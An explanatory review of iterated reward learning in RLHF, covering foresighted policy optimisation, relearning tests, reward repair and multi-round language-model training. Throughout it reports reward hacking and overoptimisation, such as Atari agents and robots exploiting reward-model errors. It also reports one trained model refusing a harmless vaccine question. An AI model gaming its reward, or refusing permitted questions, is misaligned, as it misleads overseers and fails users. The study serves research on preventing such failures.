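∇F = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The first is the usual policy gradient. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, describes how a change in the policy changes the refitted reward model, and how that in turn changes the policy's average score.

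They rewrite it using influence functions, a tool from statistics for working out how much one data point affects a fitted model. The influence of an output y for prompt x is

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the reward model's error on that output with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error over the training data, and describes how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. I(x, y) is the direction and rate at which the parameters would move if the output received slightly more weight in the training data.

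Let g be the average, over the policy's outputs, of the slope of the score with respect to φ. The full gradient is the same as an ordinary policy gradient on a corrected score:

corrected score = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

The added term estimates how much retraining on more outputs like y would raise or lower the policy's average score. While the policy writes one page and w is 1, the error on a two-page summary is 1.1 and its slope is 2.2. Both H and g are 1, so the term is −2.2. This lowers the two-page score from 2 to −0.2, well below the one-page score of 1.

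Standard algorithms such as PPO omit this term because they treat the reward model as fixed while they train the policy. Computing it exactly would also require inverting H, which has a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model.

Gauthier and colleagues expect the omission to lead to what they call alignment collapse, in which the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those outputs reinforces the errors. They add that even where retraining corrects an overestimate, the policy may already have moved on to other outputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

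The mathematics does not fully establish this account. F is the retrained reward model's score, not the true reward, so an output that led the next reward model to overrate everything would earn a bonus. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a higher F does not imply higher true utility. They argue that a policy trained on F will stay where the reward model has plenty of data and is more accurate, but they do not prove this.

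The theory also assumes unlimited labels on everything the policy might produce. With those labels, the reward model would have no errors, and the steering term would be zero, if it could represent the true reward exactly and nothing else constrained its parameters. The theory therefore concerns reward models that cannot fit the true reward. The trap in the A and B example instead comes from too few labels on B.

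### Three forms of the correction

Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) adds the steering term to the score, multiplied by a strength γ. The exact form uses the formula above.

The relaxed form replaces H with the identity matrix and g with the slope of that output's own score. When labellers give numerical scores, the term becomes

−(r(x, y) − true reward) × ‖∇r(x, y)‖²,

where ‖∇r‖² is the squared size of the slope. This lowers the scores of overrated outputs and raises those of underrated ones. For comparisons, the difference between the predicted and true chance of winning replaces the difference in rewards, and the slope factor changes accordingly. Either way, developers need the labeller's judgement of every output under consideration.

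The lookahead form avoids this by estimating the reward model's error from the size and direction of its last update, without new labels. If that update reduced one output's lead over another, the lead was probably too large.

Applied to the summaries with γ = 1, and with a reward model that has finished adjusting to the policy's current outputs, the three forms give these corrected scores:

| Form | One page, w = 1 | Two pages, w = 1 | One page, w = 0.45 | Two pages, w = 0.45 |
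|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Exact | 1 | −0.2 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Relaxed | 1 | −2.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Lookahead | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

The exact correction prevents the mistake but does not undo it. Once the policy writes two pages, a small move back towards one page lowers F, even though a complete switch would raise it. The relaxed correction brings the policy back, but only because someone supplies the missing label, the true reward of a one-page summary. The lookahead correction has no effect once the reward model stops changing, so it could help only during the move from one page to two.

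### What the simulations found

Gauthier and colleagues prove that ordinary training ends at a worse policy in one case with a linear reward model. An output y is a list of numbers, the reward model scores it by the weighted sum w · y, and the true reward peaks at a target. With a quadratic penalty on large outputs, the best policy always outputs a multiple of w. Labels on that output can change the length of w but not its direction, so the policy stays on the line along which w first pointed. It then overshoots the best point on that line.

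For example, suppose the true reward peaks at 10 and falls off as exp(−0.3d²) with distance d from the target. The cost strength is 0.2, and the line's closest point to the target is 3 units out and 1 unit from the target. The policy settles about 4.4 units out, where the true reward is about 4, although it is 7.4 at the best point on the line. If nothing pulls the weights towards zero, the reward model's score where the policy settles is exactly right, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

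In the main simulation, each output is ten numbers, and the reward model has two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and then the reward model trains on a replay buffer of 50 labelled outputs. Each round adds five outputs to the buffer. With standard training, the policy first approached the target and then drifted away. With the relaxed correction, it settled close to the target, and the advantage held across five random seeds.

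This is weaker support for FPO than it looks, because the relaxed correction contains the true reward, and a policy that trains on the true reward should find the target. In a companion simulation with a linear reward model, γ is 0.1 and the squared slope is ‖y‖², which is 12 at the target. The objective at the target therefore weights the true reward by 1.2 and the reward model's score by −0.2.

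Two further experiments changed the conditions under standard training:

- Widening the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units, which takes the reward model from about 1,400 parameters to 69,000, largely eliminated the collapse.
- With the small reward model, buffers of 1, 50 and 500 outputs did not reliably prevent collapse, but keeping every output since the start brought the policy close to the target.

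Collapse was therefore most severe when the reward model had little capacity relative to the complexity of the reward it had to learn. But the same small network did well when trained on the full history, so limited capacity doesn't fully explain the collapse. The network probably couldn't stay accurate on other outputs while fitting only the latest ones. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites related results where fresh or accumulated real data stabilised other retraining loops.

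Gauthier and colleagues also checked the assumption of strong convexity at 81 points during a run of the ten-dimensional simulation, and it failed at all of them. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with the inverse of H, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean identical directions). This supports the relaxation as an approximation to the formula, but the formula may still be wrong about how the reward model will respond, because its derivation assumes strong convexity.

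### The language-model experiment

The policy in this experiment was the small open-weight model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens for each of 500 prompts, and training moved it towards the answer with the highest score or corrected score. A frozen copy of the model served as the labeller and preferred text that it gave a high probability per token. The reward model then trained on a comparison between the chosen answer and one written by the labeller.

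Afterwards each trained model answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

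The relaxed form performed clearly better, but it also had more information. It used the simulated labeller's verdicts on all eight candidates, while standard training used only the verdict on the chosen one. A fairer test would give standard training the same number of verdicts. The labeller was also a copy of the model the policy started from, so following its preferences may have kept the policy close to its starting point. That could improve truthfulness even if foresight didn't help.

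Some of the relaxed model's wins may also reflect caution. The judge had instructions to penalize confident falsehoods, and the relaxed model sometimes declined to answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it said it could not provide information, while the standard model correctly answered that none do.

The lookahead form is the fairer test of the idea, since it chose answers without consulting the labeller. Its estimate of whether the reward model was over- or underconfident was correct 93% of the time, and it changed the chosen answer for 224 of the 500 prompts. But its lead is small, and if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. That figure accounts only for the choice of questions. Each method had a single training run, so another random seed might give a different result. The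 relaxed form's margin is also uncertain. In the paper's first version, from May 2026, the relaxed form won 56.6% of untied comparisons under a different judge.

The design of the reward model further limits the conclusions. Gauthier and colleagues trained only its last layer, which makes it a linear model on fixed features. Its error is therefore convex, which is much closer to what the theory requires than the error of a network with all layers trained. But a linear model also has little capacity, and low capacity made collapse more likely in the simulations. Training all the layers might make collapse less likely, but it might also make the approximations behind FPO less accurate.

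## Does a well-behaved policy show that its reward model is right?

Developers who want to train another policy on the same reward model need to know whether the reward model is wrong about behaviour the old policy never produced, because the new policy may encounter situations the old one avoided. They also need to know whether a run stopped improving because it found the best policy or because it got stuck. Much of the evidence comes from computer games and simulated robots, where researchers can hide the true reward during training and use it afterwards to check the result.

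### Frozen reward models in games

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all of the reward model's labels are collected at the start of training. They used 700 labels per task for simulated robots and 5,500 per game for Atari, and a program produced each label by choosing the clip that earned more true reward. The resulting policies did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. An untrained Pong player misses the ball constantly and rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably contained plenty of information about losing points but very little about winning them.

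*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the reward model stops learning after an initial phase while the policy keeps training. In some simulated tasks, the early data was enough for the frozen reward model to capture the true reward. In another, called Absent Supervisor, the policy exploited the reward model's errors and performance collapsed.

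In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model alongside a policy in nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 labels per run. They then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained jointly with their reward model, even though a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward model's score rose dramatically while the real score plummeted.

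Ibarz and colleagues also compared learned and true rewards on the trained agents' own play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model learned from simulated labels matched the game's score reasonably well on that play, but not on the behaviour that a new agent discovered.

In these experiments, persistent exploitation appeared only with frozen reward models. During joint training, labellers could mark down a loophole once the agent used it often, although true performance sometimes dropped for a while first. This supports collecting labels throughout training, but the final reward model had been corrected only for the loopholes its own agent had found.

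Joint training could also get stuck. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without human demonstrations made no progress from preference labels alone. Ibarz and colleagues point out that when an agent's behaviour covers little of the game, its clips are too similar for labellers to give much information by comparing them. Labellers sometimes tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, but this trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

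### The relearning test

Ibarz and colleagues gave their frozen-reward experiment about half a page. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, made it the centre of their study and looked for what makes the failure better or worse. Their relearning test has four steps:

1. Train a policy and a reward model together as usual.
2. Freeze the reward model.
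3. Train a new policy, with random initial parameters, on the frozen scores alone.
4. Compare the true rewards that the old and new policies earn.

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large movements. Each run collected 2,000 comparisons between clips of 50 time steps, with 40 comparisons in each of 50 rounds. A program drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model using the true reward. The researchers varied only the amount of policy training, from 1 million to 8 million steps per run (20,000 to 160,000 per round). For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each reward model, giving 50 relearning runs.

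More training improved the policies trained alongside the reward models but made new policies worse. Judging the reward models by the original policies would therefore have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues trace this to the labelled clips. With 8 million steps the clips clustered at high true rewards, while with 1 million they covered the whole range. They suggest that the clustered data makes the reward model overfit to good running. That data contains few comparisons from the transition between poor and good running, which a policy with random parameters has to make first.

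This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of example datasets. A more direct test would add low-reward clips to the 8-million-step data and check whether the new policies recover. The results also don't show how the new policies failed. They may have exploited overrated movements, or stalled because the reward model gave all poor movements similar scores (the low-variance problem described earlier).

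How much a relearning failure matters depends on how the reward model is used. McKinney and colleagues accept that developers can keep the policy and discard the reward model if the policy only has to work passably in its training environment. In iterated RLHF, the importance of a relearning failure depends on where each round starts. A policy that continues from the previous round may never return to the region where the reward model's scores are inaccurate. If developers restart from the reference policy every time, each round's policy training is a relearning run, though it starts from a competent policy rather than a random one.

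### Averaging five reward models

The design of the reward model also affected relearning. In a second task, a wall with a gap two cells wide divided a 20-by-20 grid into two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. McKinney and colleagues ran this experiment 20 times. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the old ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers instead averaged the scores of five reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the labels, every new policy did at least as well as the old one. The old policies performed about the same either way, so their behaviour did not reveal this difference.

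The old policy usually stayed in the inner room, so few labels covered the outer room, and a network's scores there could be almost anything. A single network sometimes scored an outer cell above every inner cell, which led the new policy outside. Averaging the five networks' scores makes such extremes rarer. If the networks' errors were independent and normally distributed, one network would overestimate 2.3% of unlabelled cells by at least two of its standard deviations, while the average of five would overestimate about 0.0004% of them by that amount.

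Real ensembles do less well than this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that models trained on related data can share the errors that optimisation finds, and averaging cannot remove a shared error. Averaging also adds no information about the outer room. It helped here because the outer room was worse. If the best behaviour had been there, the ensemble would have removed one of the few things that could lead a policy to explore it.

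McKinney and colleagues caution that their remedies may not work at a larger scale, since both environments are simple and HalfCheetah's true reward is close to linear. The effect of the training budget also did not appear in their smaller task, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent earns 10 points for reaching a corner. There, old and new policies both improved with more training and then levelled off, with the new ones slightly ahead. Yet beyond 400,000 steps, the reward model moved further from the true reward as measured by EPIC distance, which ignores differences in scale and certain other differences that don't change which policy is best. A reward model can therefore get worse by this measure without producing worse policies when they are trained on it.

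The researchers' tentative explanation is that in a small grid the policy either finds the optimum for its reward model in every round, so a new policy can do no better, or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

### Repairing a reward function with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function that a person has written and learn a correction g from preferences:

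corrected reward = written reward + g.

Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), needs a second, fixed policy for comparison, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the corrected reward.
2. Generate trajectories, which are records of whole attempts at the task, from both the trained policy and the comparison policy.
3. Have labellers compare trajectories from one policy with trajectories from the other.
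4. Refit g to all the labels collected so far.

Two extra terms in the fitting objective keep the correction g small where it isn't needed. One applies to pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. The other applies to the preferred trajectory of each misranked pair, so g mostly lowers the score of the worse trajectory. The next policy then produces other behaviour that the written reward scores highly, which labellers can also judge.

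A rival method that also learns a correction, but compares only the trained policy's own trajectories, got stuck in a small grid world. The agent there should water every tomato, but it also gets the written reward for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The first policy headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. The simulated labeller sensibly preferred trajectories that reached more of those three, so the correction raised the scores for that area. The next policy returned to that area, so the comparisons still left out the tomatoes in the other half of the grid and the loop made no progress.

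PBRR's comparison policy watered three tomatoes elsewhere, which gave the labeller something different to judge. A comparison policy with random parameters worked about as well, which suggests that the policy's coverage matters more than its quality. In the grid world and three larger simulations, PBRR matched or beat every alternative tested. Over nine runs per method, its advantage was statistically significant at some stage in every task except traffic control. It used many labels, from 361 to 6,241 per round depending on the task, and all of them were simulated.

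Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that if PBRR's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the comparison policy. The trained policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so its trajectories score at least as high under that reward as the comparison policy's. The labels already cover every pair with one trajectory from each policy, and the corrected reward is consistent with all of them, so the labellers must also rank the trained policy's trajectories at least as high. The proof assumes noiseless labels that reflect how far each trajectory falls short of optimal play, but the experiments used noisy labels based on total reward.

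The paper gives an example of premature convergence despite this guarantee. Once the policy overtakes the comparison policy, it wins every comparison, as the corrected reward predicts. The correction then stops changing, and the policy never tries a better option that has a lower score.

The researchers trained new policies on the corrected rewards, starting from new random seeds, in three tasks: steering autonomous vehicles as they merge onto a highway, setting lockdown levels in a pandemic, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. In all three, the policies came close to the best achievable performance. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

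Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. The insulin result shows that a reward model can pass a relearning test after one amount of training and fail it after another, so the test should run for at least as long as any later training that uses the reward model.

### Is the run stuck or finished?

The earlier example with two responses, A and the better B, makes it possible to compare several tests directly. In the stuck run, the reward model puts A 0.8 points ahead and the policy almost always produces A. In a finished run, it correctly puts B one point ahead and the policy almost always produces B. With β at 0.1, the tests give these results on average:

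| Test | Stuck run | Finished run |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new policy on the frozen reward model | New policy matches the old one | New policy matches the old one |
| Label 1,000 pairs from the current policy | Labels fit the reward model | Labels fit the reward model |
| Measure ensemble disagreement on those pairs | Almost none | Almost none |
| Measure how often the policy produces its rarer response | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
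| Label 1,000 pairs, each with one response from the policy and one from the reference policy | B wins 365 of 500 contests with A; reward model predicts 155 | B wins 365 of 500 contests with A; reward model predicts 365 |

Only the last test identifies the stuck run. The others are still useful for different problems.

**Relearning** can find outputs that the reward model overrates and the old policy happened not to reach, as in Montezuma's Revenge. It misses underrated outputs, because the new policy learns to avoid them too. Labelling outputs throughout the new run would help catch these. A new policy that starts from the reference policy produces B half the time at first, so early comparisons would expose the error. Relearning requires a full training run and, outside simulations, labellers to judge the new policy.

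**Output diversity** is a poor guide on its own to whether the reward model is right. In the example, the finished policy is the narrower one because its reward model has a larger gap between the two scores. A fall in diversity is a sign that future labels will do less to correct the reward model, but a stuck run can still produce varied outputs. The trajectories of the agent stuck near the sprinkler differed in how many of the nearby tomatoes they reached.

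Whether developers notice **ensemble disagreement** depends on which outputs they check. Suppose they fit five reward models to random resamples of three labels comparing responses A and B, two favouring A and one favouring B. Each resample has about a 26% chance of favouring B, so there is roughly a 78% chance that the five models disagree about which response is better. But developers discover this only if they have an example of B to score.

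An ensemble can also agree and be wrong. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied three networks that predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. When the researchers made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose 2.8-fold, but disagreement between the networks fell by about a quarter. Changing the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction. The networks ignored how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so their predictions had no basis for differing over the floor's friction. However, the gap between the prediction and the next real observation roughly doubled on the slippery floor. These networks predict motion, not reward, but reward models that all ignore the same feature could fail in the same way. In RLHF, a fresh label is the equivalent of the next real observation.

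New labels on the policy's current outputs show whether the reward model is still accurate for them. More labels on old outputs may not be enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that fitting a reward model to the first policy's outputs gives an inconsistent estimate for the current policy, so even unlimited labels on the old outputs may not produce the parameters that suit the new ones.

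A judge's accuracy can change even when the policy isn't trained to win its approval. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a fixed vision-language model judged whether a simulated robot had placed a cube in a tray. The robot learned only from successes that the simulator confirmed. It succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% without learning. But the judge wrongly accepted 50.0% of the failures in which the robot was still holding the cube in the air, compared with 31.1% without learning. After learning, a larger share of these failures had the cube below the tray's rim, which could hide the gap under it. The judge had made no mistakes on an earlier set of test images from the same camera, in which the robot always held the cube above the rim.

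The robot still made fewer undetected errors of this kind overall, in 0.9% of attempts instead of 5.0%. The trained policies produced only 175 such failures across 20 runs, and part of the change came from the way the researchers refitted the policy, not from selecting successes. Fresh labels would reveal these failures, but not a good alternative that the policy has stopped producing.

Measuring the reward model's accuracy on outputs from other sources, such as the reference policy, earlier versions of the policy and human writers, can reveal a better output if one of those sources produces it. If none does, a stuck run can also pass this test.

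High accuracy on a mixed collection of outputs is not enough. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on more than 52,000 comparisons each. The reward models were accurate on held-out comparisons from the same sources, yet policies trained on them did badly:

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
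|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the labelled trajectories. The reward model learned to score the signed distance between spoon and mouth, so it rated a spoon behind the patient's head above one in the mouth. The held-out comparisons had the same gap in coverage, so they did not expose the mistake. In all three tasks, the reward model scored the bad policy higher than a policy trained on the true reward. Labels comparing those two policies would have exposed the error.

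Average accuracy can be just as misleading for language models. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar benchmark results, each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other's performance collapsed. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), the accuracy of eight strong reward models in an on-policy group ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%. The policies trained on them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best policy.

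Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, although some errors do no harm to training and others ruin it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) develops accuracy measures that account for this harm. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

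## What happened when language models were trained over several rounds?

At the start of each round, developers can either continue training the previous round's policy, which already scores well, or go back to the supervised model and train it against the new reward model. OpenAI's researchers faced this choice in 2021 while training GPT-3 models to summarise whole novels.

### Summaries that began the same way

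The novels were too long for the model to process at once, so *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* split the task into a tree. The model summarised passages of about 600 tokens, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Labellers compared pairs of summaries of the same input, and each round's reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

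Wu and colleagues considered starting each round from the previous round's policy and measuring the KL penalty from that same policy. But reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied, and at one point the model strongly favoured summaries that began "[X] reflects". They therefore used the latest supervised model as both the starting point and the reference policy in every round. They gave no measurements and wrote that this needed further investigation.

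When nearly every summary has the same opening, labellers rarely see it compared with a different one, so they can hardly correct it. The same is true of the stock phrase described earlier. Restarting from the supervised model brings other openings back during training, and the comparisons from earlier rounds still include some of these alternatives.

### Poor inputs and noisy labels

The tree creates another feedback loop, because the policy's summaries at one level become its inputs at the next. Each round of training changes the summaries the policy writes, so its higher-level inputs no longer resemble those it trained on. Wu and colleagues identified this as the shift that Krueger and colleagues had described. Wu's team did not measure it systematically, but they generally found that more training on the bottom-level passages led to better-rated summaries one level up.

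Labellers also agreed with each other less when they judged the lower-level summaries they were given to be less coherent, so training on the higher levels too early meant training on noisier comparisons. The team therefore began with passages from the start of each book, added the first summary of summaries once the summaries of those passages looked reasonable, and then moved on to the whole tree.

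The final 175-billion-parameter model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and models trained only on the first branch of the tree did about as well as those trained on all of it. Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including noisy comparisons, too little tuning and a poor mix of tasks. Only about a third of the training tasks were bottom-level passages, though these are by far the most common task when the model summarises a real book.

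None of these reasons fully explains the decline, because the final model did worse at every level, including the lowest. The reward model had not become significantly less accurate on lower-level tasks, so the researchers suspected the reinforcement learning stage. They could not rule out a bug in the code or random variation between runs, so the result is weak evidence that the policy and reward model were making each other worse.

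### Collecting labels from several snapshots

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant at Anthropic over repeated rounds. Their reward models were unreliable at high scores, and the team blamed this on a shortage of labelled responses good enough to earn such scores. In each round, they therefore asked crowdworkers to compare responses from their best policy, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.

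Researchers who trained a language model over several rounds were concerned that reinforcement learning would narrow the policy's responses and so limit the variety of the new data. To counter this, they deployed several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and from different points within a training run.

In the earlier example with two responses, A and the better B, a policy that has settled on A at β = 0.1 gives only 0.67 useful comparisons per 1,000 pairs. If 100 of those pairs come instead from an early snapshot that still produces B one time in six, the batch contains about 28 useful comparisons.

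Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained without the new data, but the newer models also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies, trained only for helpfulness with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons all came from the original dataset, which consisted mostly of responses from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The other's were split evenly among comparisons from that dataset, comparisons of responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of responses from the repeated rounds.

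Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The gain therefore came from which responses the labellers had compared rather than how many, but the test does not isolate the effect of the repeated rounds.

Better responses were also harder to rank. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original dataset, 70% from the best-of-several data and 67% from the repeated rounds. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies during training did not match the reward models' predictions.

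Earlier in the project, many policies had become stuck giving the same exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to their labelling instructions, which had crowdworkers choose the more harmful response at each turn of conversations meant to provoke harmful behaviour. As a result, the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like beyond the first turn, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the user's mind.

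Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead, which would address the gap in the data more directly. More rounds under the old instructions probably wouldn't have closed that gap.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

The two teams that used human labellers could not track the true reward throughout training. Wolf and colleagues could track it because they replaced the labellers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter language model, and the reward models they trained had 70 million or 160 million parameters.

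Each of the four rounds had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated labeller chose between them.
2. The researchers trained a new reward model, always starting from the same base model.
3. They trained the policy for 6,000 steps with the PPO algorithm.

They checked the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions it had not seen. They ran every configuration with eight random seeds except one, which had four. That configuration used only the latest labels and the latest reward model, and restarted the policy each round.

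The policy trained in the first round had a true reward below zero once its KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For a response of the maximum length, 256 tokens, this means that each token is typically about 2.2 times as likely under the trained policy as under the supervised model.

By the fourth round, restarted policies kept a positive true reward even at these distances, whichever labels the researchers used. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the true reward in each round. Improvements shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

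The KL penalty did little to limit this movement. With β at 0.0001, the penalty for moving 200 nats subtracts only 0.02 points from the reward. At 0.02, the value Wu and colleagues used for most runs, it would subtract 4 points. Repeated rounds may therefore help less when the penalty is stronger, because the policy would be less likely to reach the region where the first reward model failed.

The results broadly fit a prediction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) that repeated rounds would reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the policy reaches unusual outputs for which the reward model's score no longer tracks the true reward. Regressional Goodhart occurs because the score contains random error, so choosing the highest-scoring output favours outputs whose scores are too high by chance. In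 Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the collapse at large distances disappeared while a smaller gap remained, though they did not measure the two effects separately.

The slowdown after three rounds could mean that the policy was close to the best it could do, or that it was stuck. Closer agreement between the reward model and the true reward on the policy's own outputs cannot distinguish between these possibilities, as the A and B example showed. Training the same policy directly on the simulated labeller's scores would give a useful estimate of how much improvement was still possible.

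### Old labels, new labels or both

Wolf and colleagues compared three sets of labels for training the reward model. One contained only the latest round's labels, another pooled the labels from every round, and the third took an equal sample from each round to keep the total at 1,000. They restarted the policy from the supervised model each time.

Training on the full pool of labels worked best, especially when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from the supervised model. By the fourth round, the pool held 4,000 comparisons and the other two sets held 1,000 each, so much of its advantage may have come from quantity. The equal sample is better evidence that variety helps, because it did slightly better than the latest labels alone without using more labels.

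Having more labels cannot explain all of the improvement over the first round. In round four, the reward model trained only on the latest labels used the same number of comparisons as the first round's reward model, yet it produced better policies. But the experiment did not test collecting all 4,000 labels in one round, so it does not show whether a fixed number of labels is better collected all at once or over several rounds.

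The latest-only result is also encouraging given the relearning failures that McKinney and colleagues reported. Each restarted round was in effect a relearning run. Although the reward model was trained only on outputs from an already trained policy, it guided the restarted policy well enough to improve on the first round.

Pooling takes more computation with each round. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, for a total of 10,000, compared with 4,000 without pooling. Over 15 rounds, the total would be 120,000 instead of 15,000.

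*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also supports mixing labels. Each round of its method updates the policy twice and the reward model once. The policy did better when the reward model trained on both first-round data and comparisons between versions of the policy than when it trained on either alone.

Some of the benefit of later rounds may come from refitting the reward model rather than from new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward model to the original comparisons. Each refit gives more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. This method improved on standard training without additional data. However, reweighting cannot show how good a kind of response is if the original comparisons don't include it.

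### Combining the reward models

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining all the reward models trained so far, by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters to make a single network. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods did much better than using only the latest reward model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by round four they approached the results of pooling the labels.

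Taking the lowest score is a sensible defence against overrated responses, since a response scores well only if every reward model scores it highly. But it also makes underrating permanent. Suppose the first reward model scores response A at 1 and response B at 0.2, and a later one correctly scores them at 1 and 2. The lowest scores are still 1 and 0.2, so the policy keeps choosing A. Averaging would instead give 1 and 1.1, which puts B slightly ahead.

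### Restart, continue or interpolate?

The starting point of the policy made a large difference. Wolf and colleagues tested three options, which one formula for the policy's parameters covers:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous trained policy.

Each round restarts from the supervised model when η is 0 and continues from the last trained policy when η is 1. For values in between, the round starts from an interpolation between the two.

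Restarting the policy was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Restarted policies whose labels were sampled the same way improved in every round. The same model could therefore have learned a better policy, so the continued runs are a fairly direct example of premature convergence in a language model.

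Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that prolonged training left the policy with too little randomness to find better responses. This matches what Wu and colleagues saw with "[X] reflects". The KL penalty did little to prevent it, because continued runs used a moving reference policy.

Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but they did not fully match restarted ones. The seeds with the worst overoptimisation also did not recover under interpolation, which makes sense because interpolating slows the starting point's drift without reversing it. If the trained policy is bad, the next round's starting point still moves towards it. Wolf and colleagues suggest that interpolation might match or outperform restarting after more rounds, but they did not test this.

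A policy can lose variety even when its reward is accurate. *RLoop* (2025) studies reinforcement learning in which a program checks answers, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. In one example, reward on the training problems rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy on unfamiliar problems stalled or fell from about step 140. Pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts, also stalled or fell from about that point. Correcting the reward model may therefore not be enough to restore variety to a policy that has already lost it.

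### The cost of restarting

Restarting the policy each round discards most of its training. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, four rounds involved 24,000 steps, but a restarted policy ended with only 6,000 steps of training. It has a useful skill from an earlier round only if the new reward model leads it to learn that skill again. Wolf and colleagues warn that this limits how far the policy can improve. Each run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor, plus 18 hours to score the results, even though the policy was very small by current standards.

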